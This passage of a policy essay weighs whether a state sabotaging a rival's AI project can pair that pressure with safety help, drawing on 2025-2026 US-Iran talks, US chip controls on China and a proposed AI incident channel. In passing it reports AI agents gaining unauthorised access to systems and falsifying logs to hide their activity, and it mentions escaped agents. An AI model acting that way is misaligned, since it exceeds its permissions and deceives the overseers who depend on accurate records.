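The United States has sometimes persuaded Israel to hold back. Slavin said Israel had in the past paused its attacks while Washington was engaged in serious diplomacy with Iran. In April 2026, Israeli strikes in Lebanon killed at least 254 people and led Iran to threaten to withdraw from the planned talks in Islamabad. According to Axios' *Vance: Israel offered to restrain strikes in Lebanon during U.S.-Iran talks* (2026), Israel then offered to restrain itself there during the negotiations. Such restraint can keep talks going, but a target also needs protection after the talks end, once it has given something up.

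The Islamabad memorandum named allies in an attempt to cover them. But it was signed by the American and Iranian presidents and the prime minister of Pakistan, and Elliott Abrams, Trump's former special representative for Iran, noted that Israel had played no part in the negotiations. Four days before the signing, Dawn's *Israel not party to Iran-US memorandum* (2026) reported Prime Minister Netanyahu as saying that Israel would not be a party. Dan Shapiro, a former American ambassador to Israel, predicted in Prothom Alo's *Netanyahu and Trump on collision course* that Netanyahu would avoid openly opposing the deal but would treat Israel as free to act.

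American leaders put some public pressure on Israel. Trump said he was unhappy with Israel's conduct in Lebanon, according to DW (2026), and Semafor reported that Vance told the Israelis to respect the peace process. Netanyahu responded by publishing a map of expanded Israeli operations. An agreement between two other governments did not remove Israel's own strong reasons to fight Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed group that had opened fire on it in March.

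The memorandum also made the problem worse. Its thirteenth paragraph allowed negotiations on the final agreement to begin only once the parties had started to carry out certain other terms, including the end of fighting in Lebanon. Israel could therefore delay the nuclear negotiations without attacking Iran, by continuing to fight in Lebanon.

Opinions differ on how much this contributed to the collapse. In Anadolu's *Mediators make fresh contacts with US, Iran to halt further military strikes* (2026), Pakistani sources called Israeli operations in southern Lebanon the "key factor" and said Iran would fully reopen the strait only after Israel withdrew. But Pakistan had spent months mediating the agreement and might prefer to blame a state that hadn't signed it. The dispute over the shipping route would have been serious even without fighting in Lebanon.

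The United States had reason to wonder whether Iran could restrain its ally Hezbollah, just as Iran wondered whether the United States could restrain Israel. After Israel and Lebanon signed a separate framework in Washington on 26 June, a Hezbollah politician quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called it "an attempt to derail the Islamabad process" and said the Lebanese authorities could not enforce it without a civil war.

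An AI project could also have more than one potential attacker. Under MAIM, B could meet all of A's conditions and still lose its new data centre to an attack by a third state that never accepted those conditions. If B then blamed A, the deal would probably fail even though both sides had kept it.

### Iran's demand for guarantees

Talks continued on and off after the memorandum collapsed. In late July, Oman and Qatar tried to broker a compromise over the strait. *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) reported that Trump was keeping open the option of renewed attacks. In September, American and Iranian negotiators in New York explored a phased deal to reopen the strait and lift the blockade, according to *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times.

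Iran then offered to reopen the strait within a week if the United States lifted its blockade, released frozen money and waived sanctions on oil. Trump rejected the offer (*Officials say mediators still working with Iran and US on possible deal*, Associated Press via Naharnet, 2026).

On 17 October, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, demanded "credible guarantees" before talks could resume. He said Iran had negotiated in good faith for two years and that attacks had repeatedly followed. Yeni Şafak's *Iran FM demands 'credible guarantees' for renewed US talks* takes these remarks from Iran's state news agency. Reuters reported that he made a similar demand a month later in an interview with an Iranian state newspaper. In Al-Monitor's *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026), he says Iran wants an agreement that would prevent another war and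 has discussed the form of confidence-building measures with mediators. Trump said the same day that Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him.

According to Enikos' *Ιράν* (2026), Araghchi asked in the same interview what point there was in an agreement that might be broken two months later and followed by another war. He was describing the commitment problem. Iran could accept that Trump wanted a deal in November and still worry about what he or his successor would want in January.

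Iran uses the term "confidence-building measure" more broadly than most writers on AI do. It doesn't mean a hotline or advance notice of military exercises. Press TV's *Iran FM outlines proposal to US, says seeks honorable agreement* (2026), an Iranian state account, says Washington must take concrete steps. Fakti.bg's *Iran keeps plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the table* lists Iran's public conditions: fulfilled earlier commitments, an end to the blockade, eased sanctions and access to frozen assets. By then, the mediators had suggested shortening Iran's plan from seven days to two. The United States would act on the first day, and Iran would open the strait and begin talks on the second.

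None of these steps would physically prevent an attack, but they could still work as costly signals, since each would require the United States to give something up. Their value depends on how easily Washington could reverse them. It withdrew the oil licence less than three weeks after signing the memorandum, so another licence might not reassure Iran much. Money that had reached Iran would be harder to take back, which may be one reason control of the frozen funds matters so much to both sides.

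Under the memorandum, the final agreement would have the more formal guarantee of a Security Council resolution. But the Council had also backed the 2015 agreement, and the United States withdrew from that agreement three years later.

Iran's insistence on guarantees probably reflects both real distrust and bargaining tactics. Iran has recent attacks to point to, and the demand appears in both its diplomacy and its domestic press. But a government that only wanted the blockade lifted before it gave anything up would also say that it couldn't trust the other side.

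The deadlock continued on 1 December 2026, when Qatar said it was still passing messages. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that Araghchi had recently accused Israel of trying to draw the United States back into the war, after Israel's defence minister claimed Iran was developing chemical weapons. According to Wattan News Agency's *مضيق هرمز في قلب المواجهة*, Iran's chief negotiator also refused to move towards talks until the United States met seven conditions. One was an end to the war on all fronts, so Iran was still asking Washington for something that depended partly on Israel.

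### Whether pressure produced talks

Pressure plausibly brought Iran to negotiate. In March 2025, Khamenei reportedly changed his mind about negotiating after advisers warned him that the threat of war and a deepening economic crisis could bring down the government. Iran returned to talks in February 2026, during the American military build-up, and in June it signed a memorandum while under blockade. In November, after nine months of war, it was still proposing terms.

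Sabotage may also have discouraged Iran from a dash for a bomb, its most dangerous option. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told The Christian Science Monitor in 2021 that Iran's nuclear programme was so deeply penetrated that such a dash would probably fail. But he also said in the same article that sanctions and sabotage would only lead Iran to expand the programme. Both claims can be true, because a state might avoid the one step that would certainly bring an attack while doing more of everything just short of it. In AI, this could mean that B keeps humans in charge of its research, as A demands, but trains larger models faster.

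Attendance at talks is also a weak measure of success, since a state can attend without conceding anything. In 2025 the American terms included sanctions relief and normal relations. After the 2026 war they grew more generous, with a memorandum that included a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion and a promise not to attack. The condition for compliance predicts this change when a target's trust falls. But Iran had also closed the strait by then, and could have demanded more for reopening it even if it had trusted the United States completely.

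The opposing argument is that each attack made later offers less valuable. Suppose B starts out 60% confident that nobody will attack it if it complies, and that an attack during talks is half as likely when A's promise is good as when it is not. The table uses the numbers from the spoiler example and shows B's belief after each attack, updated by Bayes' rule.

| Attacks during talks so far | B's belief that compliance will protect it | Help needed for B to comply |
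|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80 |
| 1 | 43% | 120 |
| 2 | 27% | 200 |
| 3 | 16% | 360 |

The help A must offer grows by a larger amount with each attack because it depends on the reciprocal of B's trust. By the third attack, A would have to offer help worth more than three times as much as the project it wanted to restrain. In practice, no package of research papers and testing methods would be worth that much.

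The numbers overstate the effect on Iran by giving every attack equal weight as evidence of American intentions. Iran may have learned less from a blackout that the White House disowned than from American bombs. It also still saw some value in American offers, since it signed an agreement less than four months after the attack that killed its supreme leader. But it came to demand more concessions in advance. In 2021 it already wanted sanctions relief first, and by late 2026 it also wanted guarantees before it would talk.

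### Deniable sabotage and open strikes

Deniable sabotage may leave room for talks in a way that open strikes do not. After the 2021 blackout, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, could promise revenge on Israel and still send negotiators to Vienna. American officials could deny any involvement, so the talks did not require Iran to bargain openly with an attacker. After American aircraft bombed Iranian sites in June 2025, Iran could no longer separate its attacker from its negotiating partner, and it stayed away from talks with the United States for eight months.

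Iran did meet European governments on 20 June 2025, a week after the first Israeli strikes. This supports the idea that Iran objected to negotiating with its attacker rather than to negotiating at all.

But the denial in 2021 did not convince everyone. Alireza Zakani, a hard-line member of parliament, called the sabotage "part and parcel of the negotiations". He thought Israel and the United States were both telling Iran that they would shut the programme down if Iran refused to do so itself. If B's leaders thought the same way, A would face much of the distrust that an open attack causes, without having told B what it wanted.

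The third episode does not fit the simple conclusion well. Iran was negotiating again about a month after the attack of February 2026, far sooner than after the smaller strikes of 2025. Iran needed to end the war, and closing the strait had given it something to trade. The open war also led to a signed agreement, which the Vienna talks never did. But the agreement put off most nuclear questions and soon collapsed, so neither approach led to lasting limits on Iran's programme.

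Too much else changed between the episodes to isolate the effect of deniability. President Biden wanted to restore the 2015 agreement, while Trump had abandoned it. The blackout damaged one plant, but the later attacks killed many people, including national leaders. By the summer of 2026, Iran also had a different supreme leader and much more highly enriched uranium than in 2021.

The episodes are also not independent. In October 2026, Araghchi attributed Iran's distrust to two years of attacks, so Iran's conduct after the third episode partly reflects the second. All three episodes involve an attack during talks, so a fair test would include periods when Israel held back, such as those Slavin mentioned, to see whether Iran conceded more.

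The episodes show what a government under attack asked for, and in what order, but they provide almost no evidence about safety help. A return to the 2015 agreement would have revived its promises of a nuclear safety centre and training, but the reported bargaining in Vienna was about sanctions and enrichment. The Islamabad memorandum says only that the two sides will discuss Iran's "nuclear needs".

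## Chip controls and AI safety talks between the United States and China

American policy towards China is the closest current example in AI of pairing coercion with safety cooperation. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese developers can buy or rent, while its officials discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. The pressure is economic, and there is no publicly known sabotage of either country's AI projects. China therefore knows who is applying the pressure and can read the rules. The United States doesn't appear to have offered to relax the controls in return for safer development, so the controls and the talks seem to be separate policies.

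Official American documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, because President Trump dislikes the word AI. They apply it to ordinary AI as well as to the vastly superhuman systems that MAIM is about.

### From Geneva to an incident channel

The Biden administration held official talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which mainly wanted to manage a security risk. China seemed to regard the talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had been.

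The two governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to restart official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the session was held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue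 amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up an incident channel during these meetings.

So trade officials had taken over a subject that American security officials and diplomats had led in 2024. This helps anyone who wants to exchange concessions on chips for cooperation on safety, because the same people now discuss both. But a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could also more easily halt the safety talks.

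After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each government published its own version of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agree to set up a channel for SI incidents. China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November". The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese text refers only to AI. These differences are harmless. However, the Islamabad memorandum between the United States and Iran broke down partly because its signatories understood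 one clause differently, and the text on AI incidents is far vaguer than that clause.

### What happened in November

| November 2026 | Safety talks | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | Bessent expects the two sides to share testing practices | |
| 16th | | United States releases new chip rule |
| 17th | | China threatens countermeasures |
| 19th | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; China announces more cooperation on AI | Chip rule takes effect |
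| 20th | Trump announces "joint guardrails" | Trump says China should get only older chips |

Bessent's speech on 10 November is the closest either government has come to offering the kind of help the package would include. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before developers release them, and for making sure that human judgment stays in charge of AI. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

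This goes further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views and the incident channel. But Bessent was describing what he expected to happen, and "best practices" could mean anything from a detailed testing method to a brief presentation of companies' published policies.

### The chip rule

Six days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on advanced chips and remote computing. Its announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Bessent's department had therefore helped write new restrictions on China's AI industry in the same month that he spoke of sharing testing practices with it.

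This wording likely results from a dispute inside the administration. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. If China's leaders see the rule as the outcome of that dispute, they have less reason to read it as a message about how Chinese developers behave.

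The rule is meant to close a gap in earlier controls, which covered the shipment of chips but still let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.

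The unit is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what the largest training runs use. Linked data centres count together, and renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers on this scale.

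The rule also restricts shipments to countries from which chips might reach China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the most recent of these legal summaries, dated 1 December, adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved firms. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights. The Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule.

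The data-centre control depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets, not on how carefully it tests its models. A Chinese developer that spends three months on testing faces the same licence requirement as one that spends two weeks. Developers therefore can't reduce the pressure by being careful, although a government could design a licensing system that distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

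Such pressure could cut the safety margin much as sabotage can. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 1,000 chips abroad and uses 850 for training and 150 for testing and monitoring. Losing 100 chips to the rule would cut computing power for testing and monitoring by two thirds if the developer kept all its training chips, but by only a tenth if it reduced both uses proportionally. Fewer chips may also slow the developer's progress and give safety research more time to catch up. Which effect is larger depends on how much the developer worries about falling behind, and there is no public evidence of how any Chinese company has divided such a loss since the rule appeared.

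The United States might learn a little more about Chinese AI work through the rule. Exporters are supposed to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and a data centre that won't provide enough information counts as a warning sign. These records could show how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, but not whether they test the models they train with it. Chinese companies that moved their work home to avoid the rule would no longer appear in the records.

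### China's response

China condemned the rule on 17 November, hours before Trump was due to arrive for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of going against the two countries' common understandings. The commerce ministry asked Washington to resolve the matter through consultation and warned of countermeasures.

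*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, mentions two ways China could carry out this threat. China had suspended a ban on selling the United States critical minerals, including gallium and germanium, and could let the suspension lapse when it expired soon afterward. It could also restore its controls on rare earths, though that would wreck the trade truce, which comes up for renewal on 10 January. According to the same report, the ministry threatened to act only if the two sides failed to find a solution, so the United States could avoid this by negotiating.

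Chinese companies can also respond by doing without American chips. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators broadly agreed even before the September summit that more controls would only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports a sharp fall in Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. Bessent attributes the fall to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind.

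This resembles reconstitution after an attack. The controls may delay Chinese developers, but they also give China a reason to build a chip supply that the United States can't cut off. Once China has one, an American offer to allow chip purchases in return for safer development will be worth less. If Bessent is right about the gap, such an offer would still be attractive for some years.

### The Shenzhen meeting

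Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. China described the talks as "positive and constructive" and promised greater cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, as saying Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The United States had not released its own account of the talks when Bloomberg published its report.

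American officials instead described the results in interviews and at a press conference. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, and nobody has said when the two governments will negotiate them. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure at home over growing technology outages. That pressure might explain the change just as well as anything Xi told him.

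Bessent then told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. Xi's reported remark about human control is compatible with such an agreement but doesn't mention weapons or armies. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

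It is unclear whether the promised November exchange has taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still to come. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Neither appears to have announced a separate session in which specialists compared testing practices, so there is no sign that the sharing Bessent expected has begun.

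The meeting went ahead despite the chip rule, and the rule was apparently part of the reason. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by Bloomberg, thinks China needs to stop a spiral of further export controls and sees Trump as its best chance to do that. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January. On this reading, Xi was friendly because he wanted to limit the economic pressure, and AI safety was one of several subjects on which the two sides could agree without conceding much.

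China also faces a commitment problem. Even if Washington offered to relax the chip rule for developers that tested carefully, China couldn't be sure how long the offer would last. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but he has two years left in office, and Congress can impose controls that he doesn't want.

### What the incident channel would carry

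The September agreement doesn't define an AI incident. Several American specialists told VOA, the United States government's international broadcaster, that they expected the channel to be used for incident notification rather than technological cooperation.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that either government might send an alert when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face attack in July was an incident of this kind, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to deal with more serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

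If every break-in triggers an alert, officials will get regular practice with the channel, but a rival will also learn something from each alert about what the sender's models can do. If only disasters trigger alerts, the rival will learn little, but the channel may stay unused until the first crisis.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons. If one state is sabotaging the other, it is especially important whether the channel covers deliberate attacks, because the attacker could use the channel to pass off sabotage as an accident.

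Suppose an AI agent from A has broken into B's data centre, and B thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. The table uses made-up numbers to show how confident B should be that the break-in was an accident, depending on whether A reports an accident over the channel.

| Accidents that A reports | Attacks that A disguises as accidents | B's belief in an accident after a report | After silence |
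|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

If A is honest and well informed, B learns a lot from both A's reports and its silence. In the last row, A uses the channel as cover so often that B learns nothing from its messages. A state that keeps up deniable sabotage therefore risks losing a channel it may need when one of its own models actually escapes.

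The middle row shows why Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. If A's government hears about only half of the accidents it would otherwise have reported, its alerts become less convincing and its silence becomes much less informative. China already had some reporting requirements in 2025, as RAND noted. But companies can report only what they know, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

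Public statements also don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo suggests technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies, and thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions rise if both sides can protect sensitive information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the two leaders' approval may produce only "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up on what the other side tells them.

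In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings between the two countries. Their main precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks can last when the two sides meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and each get something useful from them. Regular meetings would also let officials argue about what counts as an incident before one happens. Bessent described a broader agenda that would cover testing practices and human control as well as incident alerts. That agenda would be more useful to developers but, by Godek and Elmgren's reasoning, might be harder to sustain.

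### Talk of attacking Chinese data centres

American specialists have meanwhile publicly discussed much harsher measures. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. The report considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to build it, one has it, and both have it. CNAS expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for some coordination, and advises policymakers to manage that tension rather than choose one or the other.

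It recommends that the United States create diplomatic channels with China on AI and put AGI on the agenda. It also recommends rehearsing a scenario to work out when and how the United States might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first. These recommendations are separate, and none makes American restraint or help depend on how safely China develops AI.

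CNAS recommends ensuring that American resources and technology don't aid China's AI development. This would get in the way of an offer of safety cooperation, because a good deal of safety research would aid that development.

The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times replied with an angry editorial, which said that CNAS discusses military strikes on Chinese data centres and a possible "preemptive strike". The editorial called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism", though it acknowledged that the lead author, Jacob Stokes, had warned that such options could cause severe tension and military escalation.

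Much of the editorial is about the ties that Stokes and CNAS have to the White House. It points out that Stokes used to work there and that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official on Asia, helped found CNAS. It concludes that some of these ideas might become official policy. A think tank can thus make China feel threatened even though the American government has made no threat. But a threat also needs an assurance, and a think tank has no authority to promise that China's data centres will be safe if China complies.

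CNAS thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the main goal of China's AI community, and may never be. If Chinese officials read now that Americans are considering strikes to prevent a Chinese AGI, they might conclude that AGI matters more than they had thought.

The editorial is limited evidence of what China's leaders believe. A nationalist newspaper has its own reasons to quote the most alarming passages, and this one presented the report as proof that the world urgently needs open cooperation on AI. Hostile talk evidently didn't prevent China's government from agreeing to the incident channel, a modest step, about a month later. But a strike plan from the Pentagon would presumably have been harder to overlook than one from a think tank.

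### How much the talks have achieved

Talks have continued under economic pressure. China called the chip rule coercion but promised more cooperation on AI two days later, when it could have refused to discuss safety with a government that was trying to hold back its AI industry. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, suspects that the limited results of the September summit are close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

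Nobody has yet shown that the talks have changed any developer's safety practice. No American or Chinese company appears to have added a test or delayed a model because of them. The changes that American companies made in 2026, including the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, followed incidents with their own models. The talks began in September, so it may be too early to expect more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic first step is for each country to explain which risks worry it and what it can do about them at home.

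The case also can't show whether pairing pressure with safety help works as a bargain, because nobody has tried to make such a bargain. China takes part in the talks and faces the chip rule whether or not its developers are careful. Neither policy gives a Chinese developer a reason to test for longer, except through what its engineers might learn from the American side.

Sabotage would be harder to combine with safety talks than chip controls are. The November rule made some computing power harder to rent, and China could respond with its own trade measures while its president embraced Trump at the airport. Destroying a Chinese data centre would call for a different response. After the American strikes of 2025, Iran stayed away from talks with Washington for about eight months, as long as the hurried rebuild takes in the invented case.

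## Terms that could make the offer believable

After an attack, A has little time to make its offer, because B could hurriedly rebuild before the first meeting. A can't earn B's trust that quickly, but it can offer terms that require less trust.

### A declared halt to attacks

B will first want to know whether A is preparing another attack while it talks. A declared halt would ease that fear, but it would also give B time by sparing it the delay that more attacks would have caused. In the earlier example, a six-month halt raised a hurried rebuild's chance of survival from 66% to 90%.

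A can limit its losses by halting attacks for one month at a time and renewing the halt only while B meets an interim condition, such as not starting automated research. One month without attacks raises the chance that the hurried rebuild survives from 66% to 70%, so A loses little if B cheats. But an insincere state could easily fake a halt this short, so B would learn little until A had renewed it several times.

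A halt can also break down when it expires, much as Israel attacked Iran in 2025 just after an American deadline for nuclear talks had passed. A could promise two weeks' notice before ending its halt. A would lose the advantage of surprise, and B could use the two weeks to move its chips, but B wouldn't have to treat every quiet week as preparation for a strike.

### Pressure tied to stated conduct

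B might believe in the halt and still think that careful testing will not affect what A does afterwards. A therefore has to specify which conduct would bring pressure and which would end it. For example, A could promise not to attack while humans approve each stage of B's research and B completes certain tests before it trains a stronger model. A should also specify who decides whether the tests are complete.

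Under this rule, A gives up the freedom to attack whenever it sees an opening. B also learns how far it can go without punishment, so it may stop just short of that limit. The rule will fail if A too often mistakes careful projects for careless ones.

*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on using pressure to move a rival towards a mutually beneficial arrangement, uses Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. A threat commits a state to an act that would hurt the state itself and that it might later prefer to avoid, while a warning describes what its interests would lead it to do anyway. The essay suggests that warnings may be more credible and less provocative, and that the state applying pressure should welcome similar pressure in return.

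Letting B set conditions for A's own AI project would probably make A's rule easier to accept. The essay's warnings are harder to adapt because they are mostly about the dangers of an arms race, which nobody inflicts as a punishment. B would probably see the sabotage of its data centre as a punishment.

### Help before compliance

If B has to comply first, it may worry that A will take the concession and give nothing in return. A can ease that worry by first sharing something useful, such as a warning about a training method that B can check on a small model. A gives up some leverage this way, because B could use the advice without slowing down.

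Sending help in instalments limits A's loss if B walks away. Suppose A's help is worth 40 to B and A sends it in eight parts of equal value. If B leaves after the first part, it keeps 5 and gives up 35. But if A sends its best research first, B has little reason to wait for the rest.

Such offers could reward racing, since a state could start a reckless project to get help making it safer. A can reduce this incentive by offering the same help to any state that tests its models properly, including states that never raced. A state would then gain no extra help by racing first. But A's research would spread more widely, so A would have to leave out anything it didn't want every recipient to have.

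B might also use the help to harden its project against later pressure. That is a good reason to withhold most security advice, but a weaker one to withhold a testing method. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest another response in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to slow AI progress. A state that did this would have less to fear from a hardened project in B and less reason to sabotage B.

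### Small reciprocal steps

Neither side wants to make a large concession and then find that the other has done nothing, so they could take turns making smaller concessions. For example, A could halt its attacks for a month, and B could then postpone one training run. Next, A could send a testing method, and B could report how a public model scored on its version of the test.

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players tended to follow their opponent's last choice, which gives A some reason to go first. Players who opened with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later. The researchers' evolutionary model includes two strategies that respond to the opponent's last move, one that opens safely and one that opens unsafely. In the version of the model where success matters most, the unsafe opener does best when the maximum risk of a setback is 60%, and the safe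 opener does best at 90%. B may therefore be more willing to start cautiously if it thinks haste is very dangerous. This is only a hint, because the experimental data fit a noisier version of the model better.

A loses time by taking small steps while B continues to build. One dispute can also block every later step, as the fighting in Lebanon blocked the nuclear talks under the Islamabad memorandum. Exchanging urgent safety warnings outside the sequence would avoid some of these problems.

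### A channel through scientists or a third state

B's leaders may not want to be seen bargaining with their attacker, and B's engineers may suspect that A's advice is a trick. Scientists from both countries could discuss the advice, but they can't promise that the attacks will stop. A third state could deliver that promise from A, and A could admit to the attacks privately. Oman, Qatar and Pakistan have acted as intermediaries between the United States and Iran.

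A might use both a third state and scientists as go-betweens, since each suits a different part of the package. To use the third state, A would have to let it learn about the sabotage and accept that a mediator has its own interests. If A's intelligence service recruited one of the scientists and B found out, B would probably distrust the safety advice as well as the scientist.

### Restraining allies

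Even if A keeps its word, one of its allies may spoil the deal by attacking the rival's project. A fully controls only its own contribution, so its minimum commitment is to give the ally no intelligence or equipment for an attack. It could also promise to punish an ally that attacks anyway, though this would put some strain on the alliance.

In the earlier example, a 50% chance that an ally would attack raised the help B needed from about 47 to 113. If A's efforts cut that chance to 10%, B needs about 54. A public guarantee that A can't enforce would be worse than a modest promise, because the first attack by an ally would also discredit A's other commitments. A might instead promise to compensate B for any such attack, perhaps with computing time.

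### An incident line that stays open

During a halt, B may mistake an ordinary breakdown or an escaped AI agent for a new attack. An incident line would let B ask A what happened before responding. The line would work only if A answered honestly, which means revealing some of its own accidents and never using the line to disguise sabotage.

The line is most likely to fail in a crisis, when a government may cut it off to show displeasure. The two sides could agree to keep it open whatever else they suspend. Technical staff could also exchange a test message every week, so that nobody would mistake a broken connection for a refusal to answer.

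### Why either side would keep its word

None of these terms forces A to behave well once B has complied, but the prospect of future dealings might. Suppose A and B both have AI projects, and in each round each state either holds back or sabotages the other. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both sabotage, each gets 1. If only one sabotages, it gets 5 and the other gets less than 1. If they play only one round, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both choose sabotage.

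Now suppose they may play again, and both follow a strategy of permanent retaliation, holding back until the other attacks and then attacking forever. Let *δ* be the chance that the contest continues to another round. Continued restraint is worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*),

while a state that exploits the other's restraint now gets

5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Restraint is at least as good when

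3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*,

*δ* ≥ 50%.

The required chance is the gain from exploitation over restraint (5 − 3) divided by the gap between exploitation and mutual sabotage (5 − 1), or 50%. If safety cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint to 4, the required chance falls to 25%. Lowering the value of mutual sabotage to 0 instead reduces it only to 40%. In this example, improving the offer lowers the required chance more than making the punishment harsher by the same amount.

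If a state needs *k* rounds to notice an attack and respond, the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ 50%. Restraint then requires at least an even chance that the contest will last until the victim can retaliate, so slow detection can undermine it even between patient governments.

Permanent retaliation is also a poor rule when states can misread each other's actions, because one false accusation ends cooperation for good. Under a more forgiving rule, a state would retaliate for two rounds and then return to restraint. With the same payoffs, this deters exploitation if *δ* is at least 62%. A could include a similar path back to cooperation in its terms, so that B has a reason to resume testing after a violation.

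### Belief in a decisive breakthrough

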